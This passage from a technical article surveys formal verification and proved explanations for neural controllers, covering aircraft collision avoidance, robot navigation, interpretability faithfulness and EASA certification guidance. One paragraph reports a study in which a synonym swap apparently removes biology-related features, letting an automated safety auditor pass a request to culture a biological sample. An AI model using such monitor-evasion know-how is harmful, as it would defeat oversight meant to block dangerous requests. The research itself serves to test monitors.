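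| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted |
| If an intruder is near and the last advice was "weak right", the advice changes to "strong left" | 1 | proved |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed and regularly checked the accumulated rounding error. Katz and colleagues say that the checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them.

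Two of the properties, written out with their numbers, show what such results tell an engineer:

- **Proved on 42 networks:** Suppose the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly toward the aircraft. The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. Then the network does not advise "clear of conflict".
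- **Refuted on one network:** Suppose the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about 100 seconds, and the last advice was "weak left". The intruder is up to 60,760 feet away, behind and to the right, and flying in nearly the same direction. Both speeds are between 600 and 1,200 feet per second. Then the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict".

The counterexample to the second property was an input where the network's output differed from the lookup table's. The researchers had already seen this kind of discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network, but they decided that the 35 failures in the second row of the table were acceptable. The property in that row was a reasonable but wrong guess about good behaviour. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they sometimes continue a turn when the intruder is already far away.

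In the situation the proved property covers, the two aircraft approach each other at no less than 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than a second. In that time, a turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways. In this research, a near midair collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the aircraft are at the same height, the alert that Reluplex guarantees therefore comes far too late. Avoiding a collision depends on the advice the network gave half a minute earlier and on whether the pilot followed it.

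### Adding the flight

Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested combining their program with an analysis of where collisions are avoidable. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues did this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). For each advisory, they calculated the region where it is safe to give, approximating the region's edges with straight lines. They then used Reluplex to search for advice given outside its safe region and found thousands of unsafe cases. Some of these might never arise, because the check also covers states that an aircraft following the network's advice would not enter. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) instead built the safety condition into the network, so that it cannot give unsafe advice. In a collision avoidance test, this did not reduce accuracy.

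*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) follows the closed loop through time to find which states a flight can enter. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) extends this work. Some of the ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two similar ones, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS, which advises them to turn.

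VerticalCAS has nine possible advisories and one network for each previous advisory. In the proofs, the intruder flies level. Let h be the intruder's height relative to the aircraft, v the aircraft's vertical speed, a its vertical acceleration, and τ the number of seconds until the two are no longer separated horizontally. The plant model advances one second at a time:

h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a(k)/2

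v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k)

τ(k+1) = max(0, τ(k) − 1)

The acceleration depends on how the pilot responds to the advice, so the plant includes a pilot. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the states into small boxes, 653,600 in this case.
2. Use a verification program to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each box.
3. Start with all the boxes at τ = 40. For each one, work out where the aircraft could be a second later under any of its possible advisories, and mark every box that overlaps this area.
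4. Repeat from the marked boxes until one of them includes a near collision or the set of marked boxes stops changing.

If the set stops changing and includes no near collision, the proof covers unlimited time, since every later step reproduces the same boxes. For VerticalCAS, this happened 29 seconds after τ reached zero. Step 2 took about 5.5 processor-hours with the program ReluVal. In the earlier paper, Reluplex took 175 processor-hours for fewer boxes.

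### Where the 2019 proofs stop working

The first proof assumes that after an ordinary advisory to climb or descend, the pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared until the aircraft complies. After "clear of conflict", the acceleration can be anything up to 3 feet per second squared in either direction. Under these assumptions, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation.

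Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed the acceleration to differ from these values by up to δ. The guaranteed separation fell to 200 feet at δ = 3 and 101 feet at δ = 5, just above the limit of 100. At δ = 6 it was 12 feet, so the proof failed. The tolerance of 5 covers all the responses to climb and descend advisories that the system's designers assumed. It doesn't cover "clear of conflict", because the designers allowed accelerations of up to 10.7 and the proof covers only those up to 8.

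Some failed proofs may be false alarms caused by overestimation, but the failure with a slow pilot has a clear explanation. Suppose the pilot may follow any advisory from the last three seconds. The intruder is slightly above, and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following older advice to climb. Once the aircraft is above the intruder, the network switches to advising a climb. By then the pilot has started to follow the earlier advice to descend, and the cycle repeats until the aircraft nearly collide. When the researchers added a rule that prevents a second reversal, the system passed.

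HorizontalCAS has a much narrower safety margin. Its plant model has constant speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. When both aircraft follow their assumed turn rates exactly, which for the intruder means flying straight, the proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet, again for unlimited time. A slight increase in the permitted turn rates made the proof fail. The researchers then trained new networks with a smaller penalty for alerts, and these tolerated turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The new networks also alert pilots more often, which the safety property doesn't forbid.

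Two other changes made the proof fail for HorizontalCAS. If the intruder is as fast as the aircraft, the overestimated boxes allow it to chase the aircraft into a near collision. If the measured position can be wrong by 5% of the distance, both "strong left" and "strong right" are possible in many boxes, so the advice could keep reversing. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising or blocking reversals here too.

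### Replacing worst cases with probabilities

Reachability treats a very unlikely sequence of accelerations the same as a common one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* instead gives each acceleration a probability. In its plant model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upward, downward or not at all. The pilot responds to each advisory one second late and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

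The method calculates an upper limit P(c) on the probability that a flight starting in box c ends in a near collision. Boxes that contain a near collision have P = 1. For the others, A(c) is the set of advisories possible in the box, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ is the set of boxes which that outcome could lead to:

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′))

In an invented example, a box has one possible advisory with three outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst boxes they could lead to have limits of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.1, respectively. Then P(c) is (0.5 × 0.02) + (0.3 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.033.

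Both maximums make the limit pessimistic, so the boxes have to be small for it to be useful. In a simplified version of the problem, the first attempt gave a limit of 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. After the program split the boxes where it mattered, the limit fell to 0.0268. For the full problem, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and showed that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

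The limit is highest when the intruder is about 660 feet below the aircraft and both are descending fast, the intruder at about 78 feet per second and the aircraft at almost 100. If neither changed speed, they would be at the same height after about 30 seconds. The method also exposed an error in the limits the researchers used when generating the networks.

The 6% figure is an upper limit on the risk from the worst starting state, not the actual risk of an encounter. However, the pilot model is optimistic in drawing a new acceleration every second, independently of the last. This makes the probability that a pilot accelerates the wrong way for ten seconds in a row about one in ten million, although a pilot who misunderstood an advisory might well do that.

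### Carrying a proof over to the network

Teuber and colleagues applied to VerticalCAS the method they had used for cruise control. It starts from a proof about the physics in differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that mix computer decisions with differential equations. In this logic, [α]S means that S holds after every possible run of the program α. A star means "repeat any number of times", so the safety of a control system looks like this:

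start → [(controller; plant)*] safe

Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a statement of this kind for a set of safe advisories, called a control envelope. Their proof used an invariant, which is a condition that every step preserves. Teuber and colleagues searched for a state where the invariant holds but the network's advice lies outside the envelope. If no such state exists, the earlier proof also applies to the network, with no time limit.

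The formula for the envelope contains squares and products, which standard verification programs can't handle. The new software, N³V, first approximates the curves with straight lines and uses an ordinary verifier to look for violations. Wherever the verifier reports a violation, N³V fixes every ReLU unit in its current state, which makes the network a linear formula on a region with flat sides. A second program can then check the original, curved condition there. This step removes false alarms, and the proof for one of the networks would have failed without it.

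In the plant model, the intruder again flies level, and the aircraft accelerates at at least a quarter or a third of gravity until it complies with the advice. The check covers height differences of up to 8,000 feet and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with failures | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
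| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

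In one failure, the previous advice was to climb. The network reverses this to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

These results don't contradict the 2019 proof for VerticalCAS, because the networks and the starting states are different. Julian and Kochenderfer started every flight at a distance, either with 40 seconds to go or at the edge of the permitted heights. Teuber and colleagues start from any state in which the invariant holds, including some that a flight controlled by the network might never enter.

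Even the two "safe" results are limited. They exclude "clear of conflict", so they don't show that the network alerts the pilot when it should. Each result also covers only one network, and when that network gives new advice, the system switches to the network for that advice, which may be one of the six with failures. The team also found failures in the two "safe" networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

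### Is a map of failures a kind of understanding?

For the six unsafe networks, N³V lists every region that contains a failure, 113,874 in all. Not every state in such a region is unsafe, but the network is a linear formula there, so a computer can work out exactly which states are unsafe. An engineer can use the list to answer some questions that people usually ask of an explanation, such as whether the advice in a given state is dangerous and whether it would still be dangerous if the intruder were 50 feet higher.

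The map also helps with repairs. In the cruise-control study, about 3% of one network's inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes. Without needing to know why the network made these mistakes, Teuber and colleagues trained it further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the regions with failures. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe except when the cars were almost touching, and a simple emergency brake could take over in those cases.

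Ordinary testing can miss such failures. The team also trained a network to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship didn't crash in 30,000 time steps, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the state space. A crash required a sequence of gusts that almost never occurs at random.

A map of this kind doesn't show why a network errs. The lookup table might contain the same bad advice, since Jeannin and colleagues had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. The network might also have copied good advice badly, or its training data might have included too few similar states. Each cause would need a different repair. Comparing the network with the table at each failure would help distinguish these causes, as it did for the "weak left" property that Reluplex refuted.

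People can also look for patterns in the failures. Teuber and colleagues illustrate one failure for each of the six unsafe networks, and in five the network reverses the direction of its previous advice. Reversals also caused the 2019 near collisions in which the pilot was slow. Six examples are too few to establish a pattern across more than 100,000 regions, but an engineer could check how many of the regions involve a reversal. If most do, a rule against certain reversals might remove those failures without retraining.

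Such an explanation would be about advice, pilots and aircraft, not neurons. A failure map is therefore a good basis for understanding how the closed loop behaves, but a person still has to explain that behavior, because a list of 49,428 regions is no easier to read than the network it describes. The map also covers only the chosen property and plant model, and it goes out of date whenever the network is retrained.

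### How far the tools reach

Verification programs compete every year in VNN-COMP, which tests them on open-loop properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues adapted for control problems, came first. Programs gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, alongside much larger image classifiers.

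The 2026 competition changed two rules that matter for control. Until then, the organisers had accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample must now satisfy the original conditions exactly to overrule another program's proof. The organisers also introduced a new format for properties that allows nonlinear formulas and several networks at once. Both features would be useful for systems like VerticalCAS.

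Programs that can verify large image classifiers may not be able to verify large controllers, because for images they usually check only small changes to a single picture. Teuber and colleagues noted in 2024 that such checks sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units, whereas the largest network they verified over its whole input range had 270.

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers closed-loop problems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes its category for neural controllers, in which the plant is usually modeled by differential equations. Teuber and colleagues tried four tools from the 2022 competition on their cruise-control network, using only 0.009% of the states that N³V covered. Three reached no result, and the fourth took 711 seconds to prove that the cars would not collide within the next 0.1 seconds. N³V took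 124 seconds to prove safety for all the states and for unlimited time, but it relied on a proof about the physics that people had completed beforehand.

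## Robot navigation: explanations that come with a proof

The programs that verify collision avoidance networks can also check explanations. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) used Marabou, the verifier from the docking experiments, to explain the moves of small navigation robots. Each explanation is a list of sensor readings that a person can inspect, with a proof that those readings were enough to determine the robot's move. The method combines the two families of definitions by proving that the explanation is faithful.

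### What a formal explanation guarantees

Suppose a network N has several inputs, which this literature calls features. At the input v it chooses the action c. A set E of features is an explanation of that choice if:

N(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on all the features in E

Logicians call a set E of features an abductive explanation if fixing their values guarantees the network's output, whatever allowed values the other features take. The set of all features always qualifies, so only smaller sets are informative. An explanation is minimal if dropping any one feature breaks the guarantee. It is minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

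Take a robot with three sensors, left, front and right, each of which reads 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if there isn't. The controller brakes if

left + right + 2·front ≥ 2

and drives on otherwise. All three sensors read 1, so the robot brakes.

| Readings held at 1 | Lowest possible total | Does the robot always brake? |
|---|---|---|
| front | 2 | yes |
| left and right | 2 | yes |
| left only | 1 | no |
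| right only | 1 | no |
| none | 0 | no |

Both {front} and {left, right} are minimal explanations, but only {front} is minimum. An engineer who saw only {left, right} might wrongly conclude that the front sensor played no part.

The usual way to find a minimal explanation is to start with all the features and release them one at a time. After each release, the verifier searches for an input that agrees with v on the features still in the set but leads to a different action. If it proves that there is none, the feature stays free. Otherwise the feature goes back into the set. This takes one check per feature, but the result depends on the order. Releasing the front sensor first leads to {left, right}, while releasing the left sensor first leads to {front}. Finding a minimum explanation can take exponentially many checks.

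A contrastive explanation identifies which readings would have to change for the robot to act differently. Changing only the front reading to 0 leaves the total at 2 and the action unchanged. Changing both the front and left readings to 0 lowers the total to 1, and the robot drives on. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {front, left} and {front, right}.

Every explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive set, because otherwise all the features in that set could vary and change the action. Conversely, any set of features that overlaps every contrastive set is an explanation. A program can therefore collect the contrastive sets and then find the smallest set that overlaps all of them, which here is {front}. This is often faster than searching for the explanation directly, because small changes to the input often change a network's output, which makes small contrastive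 sets easy to find.

### Explaining a whole run

Each action a robot takes affects what its sensors read next. For a run of k steps, Bassan and colleagues define an explanation as a list of sets of sensor readings, E₁, …, Eₖ, one per step, such that fixing those readings at those steps guarantees the entire sequence of actions. The definition also depends on which states can follow which, so it includes part of the plant's dynamics.

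Suppose the three-sensor robot faces a long wall, so its front sensor gives the same reading at two successive steps. All the sensors read 1 both times, and the robot brakes twice. If each step is explained separately, the explanation consists of the front readings at steps 1 and 2. But the first reading determines the second, so the front reading at step 1 explains both actions.

The team compared four ways of finding such explanations:

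- One-shot search links k copies of the network into one large network and explains that. It uses the facts about transitions, but the time for each check can grow exponentially with the size of the network.
- Independent search explains each step separately and joins the results. The explanation is valid, but it can include readings that earlier ones already determine.
- Incremental search starts with every reading fixed. It releases readings at step 1, then at step 2, and so on.
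- Reverse search collects contrastive sets and traces them back through the run.

Incremental search takes little computation because it works through the steps in order. When it releases readings at step i, all later readings are still fixed and the earlier actions are already guaranteed, so if any action can change, action i must be the first to change. The verifier therefore needs only one copy of the network, plus the transition facts for the steps up to i.

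Reverse search begins with readings that would change the action at one step, considered alone. It then checks whether the robot could have reached a state with those readings if nothing earlier in the run had changed. If earlier readings would also have to differ, the search adds them to the set. If the transition facts rule the state out altogether, the search discards the set. In the wall example, changing the front and left readings at step 2 would stop the robot from braking the second time. But the front reading can differ at step 2 only if it also differs at step 1, so the search adds the front reading at step 1. Every contrastive set for this run includes that reading, so it is the minimum explanation on its own.

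### The grid and the TurtleBot

The first test used a robot moving on a 10-by-10 grid. Its network has two hidden layers of 8 neurons and eight inputs: the robot's position, the target's position, and an obstacle sensor for each of the four directions. The second test used the TurtleBot, a wheeled robot whose networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Their nine inputs are seven laser distance readings, taken 30 degrees apart, and the angle and distance to the target.

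The transition facts are especially helpful for the TurtleBot. When it turns by 30 degrees, each laser reading moves to the neighbouring sensor, the angle to the target changes by a known amount, and the distance stays the same. Eight of the nine inputs after a turn therefore follow from the previous state. The team used only runs in which every step, except perhaps the last, is a turn. The advantage would probably be smaller on runs with more forward driving.

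The team made 1,578 test cases from 200 runs of 6 to 14 steps. Each case consists of the first i steps of a run. The time limit was three hours per step. The averages in the table cover only the cases that finished.

| Search | Grid: readings | Grid: time | Grid: solved | TurtleBot: readings | TurtleBot: time | TurtleBot: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, one-shot | 33 | 304 s | 98% | 6 | 1,084 s | 91% |
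| Minimal, incremental | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% | 6 | 764 s | 97% |
| Minimal at each step, independent | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% | 24 | 1 s | 100% |
| Minimum, one-shot | 14 | 405 s | 30% | 6 | 2,228 s | 27% |
| Minimum, incremental | 7 | 1,396 s | 18% | 6 | 637 s | 29% |
| Minimum, reverse | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% | 5 | 267 s | 97% |
| Minimum at each step, independent | 35 | 4 s | 98% | 17 | 77 s | 100% |

Ignoring the transitions made the smallest explanations three to five times as long. Only reverse search found minimum explanations for nearly all the runs. The one-shot and reverse searches should both return the smallest explanation, but on the grid their explanations have average sizes of 14 and 7. They finished different sets of runs, which may account for some of the gap.

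One grid run took eight steps, so the network received 64 input values. Five of them, four from the first step and one from the sixth, were enough to determine the whole path. This explanation is short enough to read, and Bassan and colleagues present it as a meaningful insight into the robot's behaviour.

### Popular explanation methods on the same runs

Most explanations of this kind come from faster methods that offer no guarantee. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input and uses it to identify which features matter. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide credit for an output among the features. Bassan and colleagues used each method to select as many readings as the minimum explanation contained, then checked whether those readings forced the actions.

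| Robot and method | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, LIME | 15% | 1% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid, SHAP | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot, LIME | 20% | 0 | 0 | 2% | 1% | 0 |
| TurtleBot, SHAP | 23% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

This test is harsh because neither method aims to find a sufficient set, yet both had to match the smallest one that exists, so one missing reading counted as a failure. A longer list might have passed more often. The result still matters to anyone who reads a heat map as a list of the reasons for an action, because in at least three-quarters of even the single-step cases, the robot could have acted differently with all the highlighted readings unchanged.

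Rudin's complaint about approximate explanations does not apply to proved ones. But proved explanations are faithful only in a limited sense, because they identify which inputs were sufficient for the network's output but not how the network combined them.

### Larger networks and unfinished proofs

Bassan and colleagues' networks have 16 or 64 hidden neurons, far too few to process a camera image. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) computes explanations for image classifiers with between 20 and about 230,000 ReLU units. It uses a weaker guarantee, common for images, in which the pixels outside the explanation may change by at most a set amount ε, rather than to any value.

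The FaVeX algorithm saves time in three ways. It tests pixels in groups and splits up only the groups that fail, then switches to testing pixels one at a time when that becomes faster. It reuses the case splits from each check in the next, because successive checks are nearly the same. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search and changes only the newly released pixels. For a network with 100 ReLU units that classifies small colour photographs, FaVeX took 14 seconds on average, compared with 468 seconds for testing every pixel in turn.

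The cost still rises steeply with the size of the network. These are the averages for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels:

| ReLU units | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 100 |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 3 |

The explanations grow partly because a larger ε makes it harder to prove that a pixel is irrelevant, and partly because the verifier runs out of time. Under the usual definition, a pixel stays in the explanation unless the verifier can prove it irrelevant. On the largest network, these explanations averaged 452 pixels, and every one of those pixels was included because the verifier timed out without finding a counterexample.

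De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups: those proved irrelevant, those for which the program found a change that alters the answer, and those it could not decide. Undecided pixels remain free to vary during later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, 207 of the 457 pixels then had a counterexample and 249 were undecided (figures are rounded). The search took 74 minutes instead of four hours. The division is useful because it separates the pixels the network depends on from those the verifier could not settle.

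### Regions instead of lists

A list of fixed readings covers very few situations. If the three-sensor robot's readings could be any number from 0 to 1, the explanation {front} would apply only when the front sensor reads exactly 1. It would not cover the case where every sensor reads 0.8, although the robot brakes then too. The inequality left + right + 2·front ≥ 2 covers every case where the robot brakes and shows how the sensors trade off.

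*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding formulas like this one. By definition, every input that satisfies the formula receives the same class. In one example, a network predicts heart attack risk, and the explanation relates a patient's age to their cholesterol level.

The method, Craig interpolation, starts from two statements that can't both be true: "the input is this patient" and "the network predicts the other class". A solver proves the contradiction and extracts a third statement from the proof. This statement follows from the first, contradicts the second, and involves only the network's inputs. Any other patient who satisfies it must therefore get the same prediction.

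For the heart network, which has 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, this took 0.04 seconds per patient. The formula fixed no input at its original value, whereas an ordinary minimal explanation fixed about eight of the 13. But the formula contained 51 inequalities on average, and shortening it to about five took 12 seconds. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, the formulas had about 209 inequalities and took 10 seconds each, and shortening them for 50 images did not finish within the two-hour limit. The regions cover more situations than a list of fixed inputs does, but they are harder to read.

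### One dangerous alternative

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that some mistakes are much worse than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is in less danger than one that mistakes it for a 60 km/h speed limit. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous alternative:

1. Rank the pixels by how strongly each affects the network's score for that alternative.
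2. Take pixels from the top of the ranking and let all of them change by up to ε, with the rest of the image fixed.
3. Use a binary search to find the longest such list for which a verifier can prove that the alternative's score stays below the correct one.

The guarantee is the reverse of Bassan and colleagues'. The listed pixels are the ones that may change, and the network will still not classify the stop sign as a speed limit sign, though it could classify it as some other sign.

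For a traffic-sign network, the lists averaged 31 pixels and took 47 seconds to compute. VeriX, an earlier method that considers every alternative, needed 765 pixels and almost 26 minutes. With a different solver, ViTaX took about a minute per image on digit classifiers with up to 694,000 parameters. The team also applied it to TaxiNet, which estimates a steering angle from a camera image. For small changes in angle, the listed pixels were on the white lines near the centre, and for larger changes they were on features further ahead.

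A short list can be a bad sign in this method, although the paper treats it as an advantage. The list is empty if changing the single most sensitive pixel is enough to produce the dangerous reading. A robust network gets a long list because many pixels can change safely. The length also depends on the solver. On the same small network, an exact solver proved lists of 130 pixels on average, while a faster, more cautious one could prove only 111. Comparing this method's 31 pixels with VeriX's 765 is misleading, since the 31 are pixels that may change and the 765 are pixels that must not.

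### Proving claims about a network's internals

All these explanations concern a network's inputs. Many researchers want to explain what happens inside the network, as Hasani did when he assigned roles to the car's neurons. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, mostly language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) examines what it would take to prove claims about these computations.

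Since single neurons are often hard to label, researchers usually train a replacement network for part of the model. Its units are called features. Most of them are inactive at any time, and each gets a label in plain words. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's activity at some layer, while a transcoder reproduces a block's output from its input. The labels help explain the model only if the replacement is faithful to it.

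To define this, let H be a set of activity patterns at one layer. Let g be the computation the replacement imitates, and r the replacement. For an autoencoder, g simply returns its input. Then r is δ-equivalent to the model on H if:

|g(h) − r(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H

Ladner and Althoff call the replacement faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but they do not set a threshold. To construct H, they paraphrase a sentence, record the model's activity for each version, and take the smallest box that contains all the recorded patterns.

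They first searched these boxes for points where the interpretation changes, using replacements for five families of small open models. They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. When the box came from replacing one word with a synonym, the overlap at the worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and replacement. For rewritten sentences, it was between 0.05 and 0.38. An overlap of 0.27 means that 8 or 9 of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means that about two do.

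The paper's main illustration is a request to culture a biological sample, where an automated auditor looks for features related to biology. Changing "someone" to "somebody" appears to remove those features, so the auditor lets the request through. But according to the appendix, an optimiser found the misleading activity pattern inside the box. The box has thousands of dimensions, and most points in it may not correspond to any sentence. The example shows that the replacement's features can change within the box, but it doesn't show that a user could fool the auditor by changing that word.

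In the second part of the paper, a verifier calculates an outer estimate of g(h) − r(h) over the whole box for each layer, and a search finds the smallest δ the verifier can prove. An attack provides a lower limit, so the true worst case lies between that limit and δ. The replacement may have over 100,000 features, which would normally make the check take a lot of computation. But it has only one nonlinear layer between two linear ones, so the verifier can combine the linear steps without storing the set of all feature values. A typical check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

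For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical proved bound was below 1, about as large as the changes that inputs in the box caused in the model itself. The bounds were much worse in later layers. The errors found by the attacks also grew in those layers, so overestimation by the verifier does not fully explain the worse bounds.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the estimated error set. The proved bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features dropped from 74 to 14, though reconstruction of the original sentences became slightly worse. Still, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. They suggest that this is partly due to GPT-2 itself, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym, and a faithful explanation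 should change when the model's behavior does.

Each proof covers only one layer. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every possible output of one layer fits inside the box of inputs assumed for the next. The boxes are still too small for that, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

The definition also has a limitation that better tools would not fix, which is that it compares only the outputs of g and r. Two replacements with entirely different features can therefore be δ-equivalent to the same model. Ladner and Althoff cite research in which autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. A small δ would prove that the replacement reproduces the model's activity, but not that the labels are right. Ladner and Althoff also note that a faithful replacement may have no feature for something dangerous.

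For a controller, a proved error bound could be more useful than it is here, because engineers can carry it through the plant's equation. Recall the toy plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and suppose a verifier proves that a network's output differs from −0.5x by at most δ throughout the safe range. Then:

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + δ

The system stays safe if δ is at most 0.75, and it reaches the goal, |x| ≤ 0.1, if δ is below 0.05. With δ = 0.04, a run starting at x = 1 reaches the goal by step 6. The formula −0.5x is then both a readable explanation of the network and part of a proof about the closed loop. The faulty network that agreed with the same formula on 97% of the range would fail this check, because it differs from the formula by more than 1.4 in the remaining states.

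### A proved explanation of a dangerous action

Bassan and colleagues' explanations do not include this kind of result about the plant. Suppose someone swaps the three-sensor robot's outputs, so that it accelerates whenever left + right + 2·front is at least 2. The front reading still forces the action, {front} is still the minimum explanation, and a verifier would still confirm it, but the robot would hit the wall.

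A dangerous controller can have short explanations. The empty set, the shortest possible explanation, explains every action of the unsafe toy controller that always outputs 0.75. Explanations are short when actions depend on few inputs, so a robot that ignores its obstacle sensors tends to have short ones.

The explanation for the eight-step grid run proves that five values forced the whole path, whatever the other sensors read. So at most steps, the robot would have made the same move even if its obstacle sensors had reported something in the way, as far as the transition facts allow such a reading. This could alarm an engineer. The explanation helps them notice the problem, but the method doesn't check for it, because the definition doesn't distinguish a collision from an arrival.

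The definition could require a safe next state instead of the same action. The explanation would then list readings that were enough to make the move safe. To check it, the verifier would need a list of bad states and a description of the plant that covers every possible next state, both of which an ordinary safety proof also needs. The explanation would still cover only one run, whereas the docking certificate covers every run from the permitted starting states.

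Readability is a separate problem. Bassan and colleagues treat smaller explanations as more meaningful, but they didn't test whether people understand them. Using a proxy such as size instead of testing people is the least demanding kind of evaluation on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list. An explanation is minimal if nothing can be dropped from it, but it can still be large. The minimal explanations that incremental search found on the grid had 18 readings on average, spread over several steps. De Palma and colleagues show an explanation of a single handwritten digit that they describe as "too large to be meaningful".

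A minimum formal explanation can't be shortened the way an informal one can, because leaving anything out breaks the guarantee. If it lists 400 pixels, the only way to get a shorter list is to guarantee less, for instance by limiting how far the other pixels may change or by considering only one wrong answer. An engineer who receives a short proved explanation therefore has to check which changes and which wrong answers the proof covered.

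## Aviation rules: explanation and assurance as separate duties

In European civil aviation, the engineers who build a neural network also have to convince the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, that it is fit to fly. EASA began publishing draft guidance on machine learning in December 2021. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, defines explaining a system separately from assuring it.

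In that paper, EASA defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA seems to have included "reliable" to exclude explanations that sound plausible but don't match the network, the kind that worried Lipton and Rudin.

Learning assurance covers all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalize to new data and be robust. EASA hopes learning assurance will open the black box "as much as practicable", but the definition doesn't require anyone to understand how the network produces its outputs.

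### Who needs an explanation

EASA names four groups of people who need explanations: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it in operation, and those who later analyse what it did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators. Their needs fall into two kinds.

Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explainability, which should help them anticipate what the system will do, understand its actions and trust it. The other three groups need development and post-operations explainability, which is much more detailed. They want to trace how inputs cause outputs, find the limits of the model, detect bias in the data, and identify and explain errors in particular parts of the input range.

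A verification program can do some of that second job. N³V lists input regions where a collision avoidance network gives unsafe advice, which locates errors but doesn't explain them. EASA allows for this overlap. In Issue 2 it moved explanations for engineers into the same "building block" as learning assurance, and put explanations for pilots under human factors. So it separates the two kinds of explanation more sharply than it separates explanations for engineers from assurance.

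### What learning assurance has to show

Engineers normally develop aircraft software in a V-shaped process. They break the requirements into smaller ones, write code for each, and then test the parts and the whole against them. This works badly for a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes the W-shaped process that EASA developed with the company Daedalean. This process adds steps for managing and verifying the data and the training.

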